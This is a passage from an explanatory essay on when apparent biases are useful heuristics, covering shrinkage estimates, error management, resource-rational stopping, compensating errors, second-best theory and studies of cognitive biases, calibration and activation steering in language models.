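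In these simulations ordinary regression also beat tallying, the reverse of the earlier result. This time both methods were given the direction of each cue, meaning whether it raises or lowers the prediction. When regression has to estimate the directions from a small sample, it sometimes gets them wrong, and this gave tallying some of its earlier advantage.

When data are scarce and the directions are unknown, a heuristic may still be a better choice than ordinary regression.

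The best strength for the prior differs from problem to problem, and Parpart and colleagues identified it from results on test cases that a real decision-maker would not yet have seen. Take-the-best requires no such choice. They also acknowledge that the intermediate methods may take too much computation for a brain, in which case heuristics would approximate them with less computation. But given their result, an AI with computing power to spare should soften a heuristic like take-the-best so that strong evidence from the other cues can count, while keeping the assumption that makes the heuristic work.

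### No free lunch

Halving the average helps only if most gains are small, and take-the-best helps only in certain environments. People usually cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, to argue that no method can learn everything from the data without assuming anything.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with an example about breakfast. Every morning for three days, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. If you always guess "tasty", you will be right every day in one sequence, wrong once in three sequences, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every day in one. Every other rule has the same record across the eight sequences, including a rule that expects each day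 to be the opposite of the day before. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

Treating the eight sequences as equally likely assumes that the past is no guide to the future, since after two tasty mornings the third is still 50-50. Some people conclude from this that all learning methods are equally good, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They defend a weaker claim that does not need it, which is that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) adds that the theory gives no guidance on which preference to choose, and so leaves the choice to human designers.

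Even testing a method on new data relies on an assumption. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert imagines a scientist who compares several methods on held-out data and uses the one that performs best. He argues that if we know nothing about the world, we have no reason to prefer this scientist's conclusions to those of a scientist who chooses differently. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that such tests have a justification once someone has specified which models to consider.

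Researchers disagree about how specific a method's assumptions have to be. Gigerenzer and Brighton think a mind does better with a toolbox of specialised heuristics than with one general-purpose method. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that one flexible learner with a preference for simple patterns can handle a wide range of problems. Real data sets compress well because they contain regularities, while almost all random ones can barely be compressed. The same preference for simplicity can therefore help with problems that have little else in common.

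To test this, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, even though the images looked nothing like photographs. Language models were also more likely to generate simple number sequences than complex ones, even before any training. An AI that removed this bias toward simplicity would lose much of its ability to learn.

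Many large neural networks match their training data perfectly and still predict well, although the usual account of overfitting implies that such flexible methods should predict badly. A common explanation is that training selects the simplest of the many perfect fits. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with good predictions. The error formula still applies to these networks, but their size alone is a poor guide to their variance.

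Even an AI trained on an enormous body of text can run short of data. It may have only two observations of a new customer or tool, much as the gardener has only two plants.

### A cheap mistake and an expensive one

A smoke alarm can make two mistakes. It can ring when there is no fire, which is a false alarm, or stay silent when there is one, which is a miss. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99. If the probability of a fire is p, ringing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and silence has an expected cost of p × 99. Ringing is the cheaper choice when:

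p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

With these values, the threshold is 1%. At a 2% chance of fire, the expected loss is 0.98 if the alarm rings and 1.98 if it stays silent. The alarm should therefore ring, even though 98 out of 100 such alarms will be false. Someone who counted only right and wrong verdicts would call the alarm heavily biased towards fire, but correcting that bias would make the house more dangerous.

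The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle apply this reasoning to people in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). Error management, as the general idea is known, predicts that where one mistake was much more harmful during human evolution, people will lean towards the other. For example, people tend to judge an approaching sound as nearer than a receding one at the same distance. This may make them step aside a moment too early, but it makes them less likely to step aside too late, which can be fatal.

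The pattern fits the theory, but nobody can measure how bad each mistake was for our ancestors. Someone who already knows which way a bias runs can usually think of a reason the opposite mistake would have been worse. The theory is more convincing when researchers predict a bias from the known consequences of each mistake before looking for it.

Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson also object, in *The subtleties of error management* (2010), that biased action may be justified when one kind of error does more harm than another, but this does not by itself justify biased belief. A fire alarm can estimate the chance of fire accurately and still ring when that chance is only 1%.

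Exaggerating the danger as well can lead to worse decisions. Suppose the true chance of fire is 0.2%. An accurate alarm stays silent, with an expected loss of 0.002 × 99 = 0.198. An alarm that multiplies every probability by ten to be safe estimates 2% and rings, with an expected loss of 0.998. This counts the harm from a fire twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. The exaggerated estimate would also mislead anyone who used it for another purpose, such as setting an insurance premium.

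A biased belief can still be the best option if the decision threshold can't be changed. Suppose a fire alarm should ring when the chance of fire exceeds 1%, but its bell rings only when the sensor reports a chance above 50%, and the owner can adjust only the sensor. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, so the sensor has to multiply the true odds by 99 to bring them up to even. Its reports will be very inaccurate, but the alarm will ring at exactly the right times. If someone then corrected the sensor, the alarm would stay silent until a fire was more likely than not.

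Evolution may have been similarly restricted in people, if it could alter what they perceive more easily than how they decide. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether this happened, because the accurate sensor with a low threshold rings on the same occasions as the inaccurate sensor with a high threshold.

A self-modifying AI has less reason to keep exaggerated beliefs when its threshold for acting is a number it can edit. But a neural network that maps input directly to action may have no separate estimate and threshold. Its caution would then be spread through the same weights as its knowledge, and it would be hard to correct one without disturbing the other.

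### When to stop thinking

In the 1950s, Herbert Simon proposed that people satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough. Someone looking for a flat might decide what they need and take the first flat that has it. Gigerenzer and Brighton stress that Simon attributed satisficing to the problems people face as well as to human limitations.

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made the idea more precise in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program would do best on a given machine in a given environment. By this standard, a chess program that finds a decent move in time is better than one that would find a brilliant move but runs out of time first.

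Lieder and Griffiths apply a similar idea to psychology in resource-rational analysis, which their work on anchoring illustrates. It works out which shortcuts a person with limited computation should take. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe its central quantity, the value of a computation:

value of a computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

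A person, or a program, should continue as long as the value is positive.

Anchoring gives a simple example. Suppose that someone starts from an anchor that is 100 too high, and that each step of thinking halves the remaining error. After n steps, the total cost is:

total cost = 100 / 2ⁿ + (cost per step × n)

The table gives the totals for two prices of thinking, with each unit of error costing 1.

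| Steps | Error left | Total at 3 per step | Total at 0.1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.25 | 18.25 | 6.650 |
| 5 | 3.13 | 18.13 | 3.625 |
| 6 | 1.56 | 19.56 | 2.163 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 24.39 | 1.191 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 27.20 | 1.095 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 30.10 | 1.098 |

If each step of thinking carries a penalty of 3, it is best to stop after five steps. The fifth step removes 3.13 of error, but a sixth would remove only 1.56, so the estimate remains 3.1 too high. If the penalty is 0.1 per step, it is best to stop after nine steps, so the bias shrinks to 0.2 but does not disappear.

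Here the bias exists only because thinking uses time and computation. In the gardener's problem, more computation would not have helped, because she could work out the average of her two plants in a second and halving it would still be better.

The experiments on anchoring partly fit the model. In Lieder and colleagues' bus experiment, people adjusted further from the anchor when they lost points for errors, and less far when they lost points for taking time. But Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the wheel of fortune. The model can explain this if further thought would not have helped. Someone who knows very little about the membership of the United Nations may be unable to improve their guess by thinking longer, even for a large reward.

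How far people stopped from the truth is harder to explain. In the bus experiment, participants moved less than half of the distance to the correct answer even when errors were penalised and time was not. Under the model, if thinking longer really had no downside, they would have continued for as long as it improved their predictions. Perhaps thinking is tiring, or perhaps they could not learn much more from the past departures. Both explanations are plausible, but they are additions to the model after the fact.

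Critics of resource-rational models object that such additions can make any bias look rational. In the halving model, someone who stops after two steps, with an error of 25, is behaving optimally if the penalty for each step is between 12.5 and 25. Someone who stops after seven steps is behaving optimally if the penalty is between 0.39 and 0.78. Every stopping point is optimal for some penalty, so a researcher who infers the penalty from the behaviour will always find the behaviour rational. The model makes a prediction only when the penalty is fixed by something other than the behaviour, or when an experimenter changes the penalty and predicts which way people will move. The bus experiment passed the second kind of test.

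Working out whether to think further also takes thought, which creates a regress. One solution is to learn from experience what usually works. Oh and Gobet describe a model by Lieder and Griffiths in which an agent gradually learns which way of thinking suits which type of problem, so it does not have to work this out afresh each time.

For a computer program, the price of thinking is easier to measure. Oh and Gobet describe a method by De Sabbata and colleagues for training language models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer. The training reward for a piece of reasoning is:

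reward = increase in the log-probability of the correct answer − (price per token × number of tokens)

Models penalized during training for each token (a word or part of a word) learned to reason briefly about easy problems and at greater length about hard ones. The developers still had to choose the size of the penalty, and a model trained with a large one may stop too early for a user willing to wait.

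## How does correcting a mistuned system differ from discarding a useful heuristic?

If a language model stops reasoning too early for a patient user, its developers may have set the penalty per token too high during training. Retraining it with a lower penalty would correct the mistuned system. Removing the penalty would also keep the model from stopping too early, but it would discard a useful heuristic. The model would then have no reason to be brief about anything, and the user might wait ten minutes for the answer to 12 × 12.

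### Two comparisons

Whether a change helps depends on the system's goal, its environment and the resources it has. Once these are fixed, one can compare average losses, with the cost of computation included:

L(s) = average loss with the mechanism at setting s

L(none) = average loss without the mechanism

The mechanism is mistuned at setting s if some other setting has a lower loss. It is a useful heuristic at setting s if L(s) is lower than L(none). It is outdated if L(s) was lower than L(none) under earlier conditions but no longer is.

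The average has to cover everything the system is likely to meet, including rare events, or double-checking would look like a waste.

L(none) also depends on what the system would do without the heuristic. Take-the-best is very useful to an agent that could otherwise only toss a coin, but perhaps not to one that has a Bayesian network and several days to run it.

Because "mistuned" and "useful" come from different comparisons, the same bias can be both.

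### More tomato plants

The gardener who halved the average of her two tomato plants had such a bias. Her fertiliser adds 1 cm on average, with a variance of 4, and she wants the factor that gives the smallest expected squared error when she multiplies her average by it. That factor is:

best factor = gain² / (gain² + variance / number of plants)

With two plants, this is 1 / (1 + 2), or one third. With 100 plants, it is 1 / (1 + 0.04), or about 0.96. The table compares the errors as her data grow.

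| Plants | Error if she halves | Best factor | Error with the best factor | Error with no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.0385 | 0.04 |

With two plants, dividing by three would be slightly better than halving, so halving is mistuned. It is still useful, because her error would rise from 0.75 to 2 without it. If an AI in her position noticed a bias of −0.5 cm and deleted the rule that caused it, its estimates would become much worse.

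Halving the average stops helping long before shrinking it does. With 12 plants, halving is no better than using the plain average, but shrinking by the right amount still cuts the error by a quarter. With more plants, halving is worse than the plain average. By 100 plants, it has more than six times the error, and deleting the rule is almost as good as retuning it.

In this example the best retuning always beats deletion, because the gardener can choose any factor, including 1, which means no shrinkage. But if she wrongly believed that the gain was 3 cm, she would use a factor of 0.82 with her two plants, and her error would be 1.37, which is larger than if she had kept halving.

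The example also shows that whether a change counts as retuning or deleting depends on how one describes the mechanism. An AI that thinks of tallying and ordinary regression as unrelated methods can only swap one for the other. If it knows that they are opposite ends of one scale, as Parpart and colleagues showed, it can pick a better point in between.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a planner always guesses that a 100-hour job will take 70 hours. After missing some deadlines, it learned to multiply every guess by 1.4, so it now plans for 98 hours, which is nearly right.

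Someone inspecting this planner would find two biases, and could correct either or both:

| Guess | Padding | Plan for a 100-hour job | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 hours | × 1.4 | 98 hours | 2 hours short |
| 70 hours | None | 70 hours | 30 hours short |
| 100 hours | × 1.4 | 140 hours | 40 hours over |
| 100 hours | None | 100 hours | None |

These are compensating errors. They partly cancel, so removing only one makes the results worse. Without the padding, the planner would miss every deadline, even though the padding looks like a fault because it inflates every estimate by 40% for no stated reason. Correcting only the guess is even worse than removing only the padding.

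The padding is a useful heuristic by the definition above. The optimistic guess is one too, because the plan gets worse if the planner drops the guess and keeps the padding. Each is useful only while the other is there. An AI that made one change at a time and kept only the changes that helped would never reach the last row of the table, although it could get very close by raising the padding to 1.43.

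There are still good reasons to correct both the low guesses and the padding. The planner may guess familiar jobs accurately and underestimate only new kinds of work. The padding would then raise a correct estimate of 100 hours to 140. A colleague who asks for the planner's first guess will also hear "70 hours" and may not know to add anything. The fire alarm with the exaggerating sensor had the same weakness.

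### The theory of the second best

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1956) gives a general result from economics about this kind of problem. If an economy must meet several conditions at once to be at its best, and it cannot meet one of them, meeting all the others is not necessarily the best it can do.

*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) compares the theory to baking a chocolate cake for friends and finding that you forgot the chocolate. You could follow the rest of the recipe exactly, but it would be better to choose another recipe or buy a cake.

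Lancaster's own illustration, which Gradoz quotes from a later memoir, was an economy with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose price the government regulates. In an ideal economy, every price would equal marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. But Lancaster showed that with the unregulated monopoly in place, the regulated price should generally be above marginal cost. For example, if customers can switch between the two monopolies' goods, a low regulated price would draw even more of them away from the unregulated monopoly, which already sells too little because it charges too much.

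The planner is in the same position if it can't improve its guesses. It should multiply them by 1.43, even though an ideal planner would guess accurately and add no padding.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates Lipsey and Lancaster's mathematics from its economic interpretation and argues that their theorem applies in many domains besides economic policy. That supports using it here, provided that the parts of the system interact. The theorem gives no reason to expect every correction to backfire. According to *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, when there are two or more violations, removing one is not guaranteed to help. It sometimes does help, as when a planner underestimates the work and also forgets to allow for meetings. Both errors make its plans too short, so correcting either one is an improvement.

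Economists disagree about what to do when nobody knows enough to work out the second-best policy. According to *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (Lipsey, 2012), Yew-Kwang Ng argues that one should then follow the ideal rules wherever possible, and that this holds under quite general conditions. Lipsey rejects this because the effect of any one change depends on its context. *Generality versus Context-Specificity* adds that Ng's own assumptions favour leaving things as they are. Ng replied in *Theory of Third Best* that he had never tried to refute the general theorem, and that piecemeal reforms can still be useful if applied appropriately.

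Ng's advice is plausible for a planner that has no idea whether its guesses are too high or too low. Such a planner has no reason to adjust in either direction, so adding no padding is a sensible default. But that default is a bad choice once the planner has learned that its guesses come out 30% short. Most systems that have been working for a while have learned something of this kind, and their odd habits may be the only record of what they learned.

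The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal, as long as we describe states by the things that are valuable in themselves and more of each is always better. What matters in a plan is its accuracy, not the number of faults in the planner. The planner with two faults is therefore closer to the ideal than the planner with one, since 98 hours is closer to 100 than 70 is.

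### Fixing one bug of two

In a forum discussion about self-modifying AI, two participants disagreed about how dangerous compensating errors are. One argued that AI systems can do well despite serious bugs. For example, OpenAI once found that its video game bots were losing reward whenever they reached level 25. If a self-modification introduced a bug like that, the AI would learn less efficiently, notice the drop and undo the change.

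The other participant suspected that some serious bugs are harmless only because another bug cancels them out. Training normally adjusts a model's weights in whichever direction improves its score. Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the direction and also writes the score with the wrong sign. The model still learns normally. The participant worried that an AI would fix only one of these mistakes, and training would then make the model worse.

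The first participant replied that anyone who did this would notice immediately. The model would get worse with every step of training, so the AI would either put the bug back or look for the other one. It could also try the change on a copy of itself before adopting it.

This is a good reply when the damage is quick and easy to see, as it would be with the reversed signs. The planner would also find out fairly soon, after a few jobs had run 30 hours over. The reply is less reassuring when the remaining error also affects how the system judges the result. *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, an essay the worried participant mentioned, opens with an example of this. A. J. Jacobs spent a year trying to follow every commandment in the Bible and found that many, such as the one to stone adulterers, are now impossible, illegal or embarrassing to obey. Yet very few of the Americans who call the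 Bible the word of God seem troubled by such rules.

Someone might believe that every one of these commandments is binding but ignore the violent ones in practice. The belief and the inconsistency are compensating errors. If this person became perfectly consistent without re-examining the belief, they might start stoning people. They would not notice the mistake, because their behaviour would have improved by their own standard. A self-modifying AI that removes its inconsistencies runs the same risk if one of its firmly held beliefs is false and an inconsistency was keeping the AI from acting on that belief.

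### Do heuristics go out of date?

Halving the average became outdated when the gardener had more plants. AI systems have been getting more data and computation for decades, so one might expect most of their heuristics to become outdated too, along with any they have copied from people.

Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, gives some reasons to expect this. He traces much of human thinking to three limits: people have little time to learn, a single brain to compute with, and no way to copy its contents directly into another. Machines need not share any of these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, which Griffiths equates to someone talking nonstop since the first pharaohs, over 5,000 years ago. A human life lasts less than a million hours, so people have to rely on good inductive biases,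 whereas AI developers can often buy more data instead.

Griffiths says that people break problems into subgoals because their computation is limited. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube need around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves and work through intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. But every position of the cube can be solved in no more than 20 moves, and a computer that stores the shortest paths in an enormous table can look them up without using subgoals.

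If the aim is to use as few moves as possible, subgoals are outdated for that computer. They are still useful for a person, who can learn the human method from a short booklet but could never memorise the table. They would also be useful for a toy robot with very little memory. Knowing a heuristic's age is little help in judging whether it is outdated unless you also know the resources of the system that uses it.

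The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This always helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and the built-in knowledge sometimes got in the way. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, which are general methods that could use much more computation.

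His best-known example is chess. Many researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed in 1997 when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

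Sutton's cases show that heuristics that help today can become a burden later. They do not show how often this happens, because he picked prominent examples and did not count the shortcuts that researchers kept. By his own account, modern computer vision networks have dropped most of the older assumptions about edges and shapes but still use one such shortcut, convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how far the lesson extends, and which problems are enough like search and learning for it to apply.

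Sutton also objects only to shortcuts that researchers put in by hand. He wants systems that can find "good approximations" for themselves, and an approximation that saves computation is a heuristic. An AI that took his advice would discard many of its designers' rules and then learn replacements, some of which would also be biased.

A self-modifying AI would need heuristics because the computation needed to solve many problems exactly grows too quickly for any computer. A chess position typically allows about 30 moves, so a program that examined every continuation would need about 30 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could look only two moves further, one for each player. A computer a million times faster could look four moves further, and most games would still be far from over. Search methods can skip many continuations, but at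 some point the program has to stop and estimate who is winning.

Data can stay scarce too. Griffiths says that particle physics and cosmology may never have much of it, and that some software has to adapt to each new user before the user loses patience. Time is also short for a system that drives a car, however fast its processor is.

More often, extra computation changes the best setting of a heuristic without making it useless. In the halving model of anchoring, the best stopping point moved from five steps to nine when each step took less time. An AI that got faster hardware but still stopped after five steps would be mistuned. If it instead discarded its stopping rule, it would keep correcting ever smaller errors after the improvement no longer justified the computation.

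### Choosing a response

The response to a bias therefore depends on how the loss would change if the AI adjusted the mechanism, removed it, or changed something else at the same time.

| Kind of bias | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Mistuned setting | A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy | Reset it |
| Useful heuristic, well tuned | Dividing the average of two plants by three | Keep it |
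| Useful heuristic, mistuned | Halving the average of two plants | Keep the rule and change the factor |
| Outdated setting of a sound mechanism | Halving the average of 100 plants | Change the factor to 0.96, or drop the rule if that is simpler |
| Outdated heuristic | Finishing one side of the cube first, with a table of shortest solutions to hand | Replace it, and keep a copy in case the table is unavailable |
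| Compensating errors | Guessing 70 hours for a 100-hour job and multiplying by 1.4 | Correct both together; if the guess can't be fixed, keep the padding and tune it |

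## Are the biases of today's AI systems errors or useful heuristics?

Language models show anchoring, framing effects, overconfidence and many of the other biases that psychologists have found in people. To find out whether one of these biases is mistuned or useful, researchers would have to compare a model's results with and without it. In most experiments so far, researchers have only counted biased answers, and some of those answers were reasonable.

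### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models for eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios with blanks, such as one about a craftsman who wants to estimate a tool's weight. They filled in each scenario's blanks in 25 ways and wrote each version at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts. Every model answered all the prompts, some of them at several levels of randomness, for a total of 2.8 million responses. A program identified which multiple-choice answer each response favoured, and the researchers counted how often this was the answer the bias predicts.

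All 45 models gave some biased answers. The rate ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to 57.3% for the smallest version of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. The highest rates are hard to interpret because the questions had no control version without the trigger. A model too weak to understand a two-option question would pick the biased option half the time by chance.

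The rate also varied by bias. Averaged over all the models, about 12% of answers showed confirmation bias, the preference for evidence that supports what one already believes. About 53% showed representativeness bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype.

Some of these answers are plainly errors. Knipper and colleagues illustrate framing with two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. Anyone who picks the second because "success" sounds better has picked the worse surgeon, since the first succeeds 89% of the time. Working that out takes one subtraction, so the shortcut saves almost no effort.

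Their illustration of representativeness is less convincing. You meet an electrician and a therapist, one wearing overalls and the other dress trousers. Guessing that the therapist is the one in dress trousers counts as biased, on the grounds that either person is equally likely to be the therapist. But clothes are evidence of a person's job. Suppose half of electricians and 2% of therapists wear overalls, and the rest wear dress trousers. The odds that the therapist is the one in dress trousers are then (0.98 × 0.5) to (0.02 × 0.5), or 49 to 1. There may be moral reasons not to guess people's jobs from their clothes, but the guess is good by the standard of accuracy.

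One of the real test questions has the same problem. It asked whether a photographer was more likely to be Benjamin, who had tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, or the formally dressed James. A model from Google answered that there was no definitive link between clothes and profession, but that Benjamin's style was more common in creative fields. Knipper and colleagues scored this as irrational because the unbiased answer was "It could be either". The clue is weak, but a model that ignored all such clues would guess worse than one that used them. The "bias" therefore looks like a useful heuristic in at least some of these questions.

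More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases. The share of answers showing availability bias, the tendency to overrate the chance of things that come easily to mind, fell from 28% with the shortest prompts to 13% with more detailed ones. But overattribution bias, the tendency to blame people's behaviour on their character rather than their situation, rose from 33% to 48%. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the extra detail drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

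### Telling a model not to be biased

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did use control versions in *CogBias*. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, three models from 2024, on pairs of questions, one with a trigger for a bias and one without. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager and estimates the chance that a new line of eco-friendly cleaning products will succeed. The second version adds that another company recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%.

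The order of the options had the strongest effects. When the models compared two answers to a question, GPT-4o-mini's choice depended on which answer came first in 30% of cases, Llama's in 56% and Qwen's in 66%. On opinion questions, all three picked the first option between 77% and 79% of the time, compared with 36.8% expected by chance. An item's position in a list is normally unrelated to its quality, so this bias seems to bring no benefit.

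Huang and colleagues then added instructions meant to reduce bias, such as to think carefully and use only the objective facts. On the opinion questions, a score for position independence rose by 40.5 points. On questions about judgement, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on average, although it rose for some biases and fell sharply for others:

| Bias | What it is | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
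|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Overrating one's influence on events | 16.5% | 24.2% |
| Framing effect | Answering differently when the wording changes | 17.7% | 24.3% |
| Mental accounting | Treating money differently depending on its label | 33.4% | 16.8% |
| Disposition effect | Selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost | 82.4% | 62.8% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Giving too much weight to rewards that come soon | 42.8% | 21.8% |

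Huang and colleagues suggest that the instructions may interfere with valid heuristics for decisions about money and time. If they do, that would be direct evidence that debiasing can discard something useful. But "accuracy" on the judgement questions means only that the model gave the same answer as it did without the trigger. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance of success in both versions of the cleaning-products question, but 50% when told to think carefully. Its measured accuracy falls from 100% to zero, even if 50% is the better estimate.

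Sometimes the answer should also change with the trigger. Another company's success with similar products is relevant to whether yours will succeed, since it shows that people buy such products, or perhaps that you will face a strong competitor. A good forecaster would consider it, but a model that ignored it would get a perfect score.

The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the instructions changed the models' answers, but not whether the old or new answers were better. One could test the suggestion about heuristics by giving models a long series of investment decisions with known returns and seeing whether they earn less when told to avoid bias.

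The gain on the opinion questions is also less clear than it looks. In Huang and colleagues' example, the debiased version shuffles the options and adds a note that they are in random order. If the usual first option was popular for its content, shuffling alone would have made models pick the first position less often. The score is also highest when a model picks the first option half the time, although an unbiased model would do so only 36.8% of the time. Still, nobody has proposed a benefit from preferring the first option, so reducing this preference is unlikely to do harm.

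### Steering a model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a text. Researchers can record them, and with an open model they can also change them while the model is running. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama and Qwen under two kinds of prompt, one that encouraged the model to trust a heuristic and one that warned against it. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, v, and they then subtracted some multiple of it as the model answered questions:

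new activations = old activations − α × v

The number α sets how strong the push is. With the best settings, this reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%.

Huang and colleagues also tried pushing the activations in random directions, and in eight comparisons they found no statistically significant difference between these and the learned direction. The learned direction did slightly better in five and the random ones in three. The researchers think the learned directions have a small systematic advantage, but their results better fit their other explanation, that any large enough disturbance reduces the measured bias. The reduction therefore doesn't show that v represents the bias or that they had partly removed it.

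A disturbance can eliminate measured bias by damaging the model. In preliminary tests, disturbances strong enough to eliminate all measured bias also reduced accuracy to zero on questions as easy as "What is the capital of France?" A model that can no longer follow a question may stop giving biased answers along with correct ones.

Huang and colleagues used 25 standard tests to measure how much ability the models lost after steering. Llama's average score fell by less than one percentage point, but for these tests they used much weaker steering, which reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. They did not show that Llama could keep its abilities with the larger reduction. They steered Qwen more strongly against two of the four families of bias. Steering against judgement biases lowered its average score by 19.0 points and its score on a test of medical knowledge by 50.5 points. Steering against biases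 in processing information lowered its average score by 10.8 points.

Such a loss might mean that the biases and the abilities depend on the same mechanisms, as they would if the biases came from useful heuristics. But strong random pushes might have done just as much damage, and none of the 25 tests included them.

### Where the biases come from

The first source of bias is the text that models learn to predict. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% when the answer was 29. People write "30" far more often than "29", and the model seems to have favoured the more common number. It also correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when they were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they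 were unlikely strings of words.

Favouring common words and numbers works very well for predicting text, and it also helps when the evidence is unclear. If a smudged price tag could show either $30 or $29.37 and you know the shop mostly uses round prices, $30 is the better guess. But counting letters involves no unclear evidence, so the rule only adds errors. The heuristic is outdated for this task, though the same model may still need it for others.

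GPT-4's probability estimates were also inconsistent. The probabilities it gave for an event happening and not happening should add up to 1, but they systematically did not. People's estimates have similar errors. The similarity could be because the model learned from human writing, although similar errors can have different causes.

A second source of bias is the training after text prediction, which teaches models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Huang and colleagues attribute the tendency to agree with users, and the preference for long answers, to this stage. In *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction training made some cognitive biases stronger. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), they swapped the instruction data of two models and found that a model's pattern of biases resembled that of models with the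 same original training more than that of models with the same instruction data. If this holds generally, an AI that could redo only its later training might change how strong its biases are without much changing which ones it has.

The third possible source is the way a model is built, and in particular the order in which it processes text.

### Overconfidence after preference training

The clearest case of mistuning in language models is a loss of calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on part of a large multiple-choice exam. The gap was 0.7 percentage points before the model's later training and 7.4 afterwards. Xiao, Hou and colleagues describe the same pattern in newer models in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). They link it to preference training, which pushes a model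 to concentrate on one favoured response, and they reduced the overconfidence with further training.

Suppose a model is 90% confident in a set of answers and only 70% of them are right. One standard repair, known as temperature scaling, takes the log-odds of each probability and divides them by a constant:

corrected log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

With T = 2.6, a confidence of 90% becomes 70%, and a confidence of 99% becomes 85%. The model's top-ranked answer stays the same, so its accuracy doesn't change. This case fits the definition of a mistuned setting almost perfectly, because the same mechanism works better with a different number and nothing useful is lost.

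In practice, a single value of T may not be enough. If the model is overconfident about law and well calibrated about geography, any T that corrects its overconfidence about law will worsen its calibration about geography. According to Huang and colleagues, earlier work found that temperature scaling does not fully solve the problem, and that the confidence models express in words is a poor guide to whether they are right.

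Whether a bias is an error also depends on the goal. If the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, an overconfident model may be well tuned to get high ratings, but it is mistuned for someone who has to decide whether to rely on its answer or get a second opinion.

### Does reading in order make bias unavoidable?

Most language models can use only earlier words when they process each word in a text, a restriction called causal masking. Given two options, such a model can use the first when processing the second, but not the reverse. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, claim to prove that causal masking makes order effects and anchoring inevitable, and that removing order effects exactly would take an impractical amount of computation.

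Their theorems are weaker than the title suggests. If the title were accurate, an AI of this kind could not remove these biases by adjusting its weights and would have to change its basic design or use far more computation.

The claim about computation concerns only the method of running the model on every order of the options and averaging the results. For n options this takes n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 runs, which is 120 for five options and 3,628,800 for ten. Many comparisons involve just two options and need only 2 runs.

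Averaging over a random sample of orders takes much less computation. By Wu and colleagues' formula, the typical remaining error in a probability after k runs is at most 0.5 / √k, which is at most 5 percentage points after 100 runs and 1 point after 2,500, regardless of the number of options.

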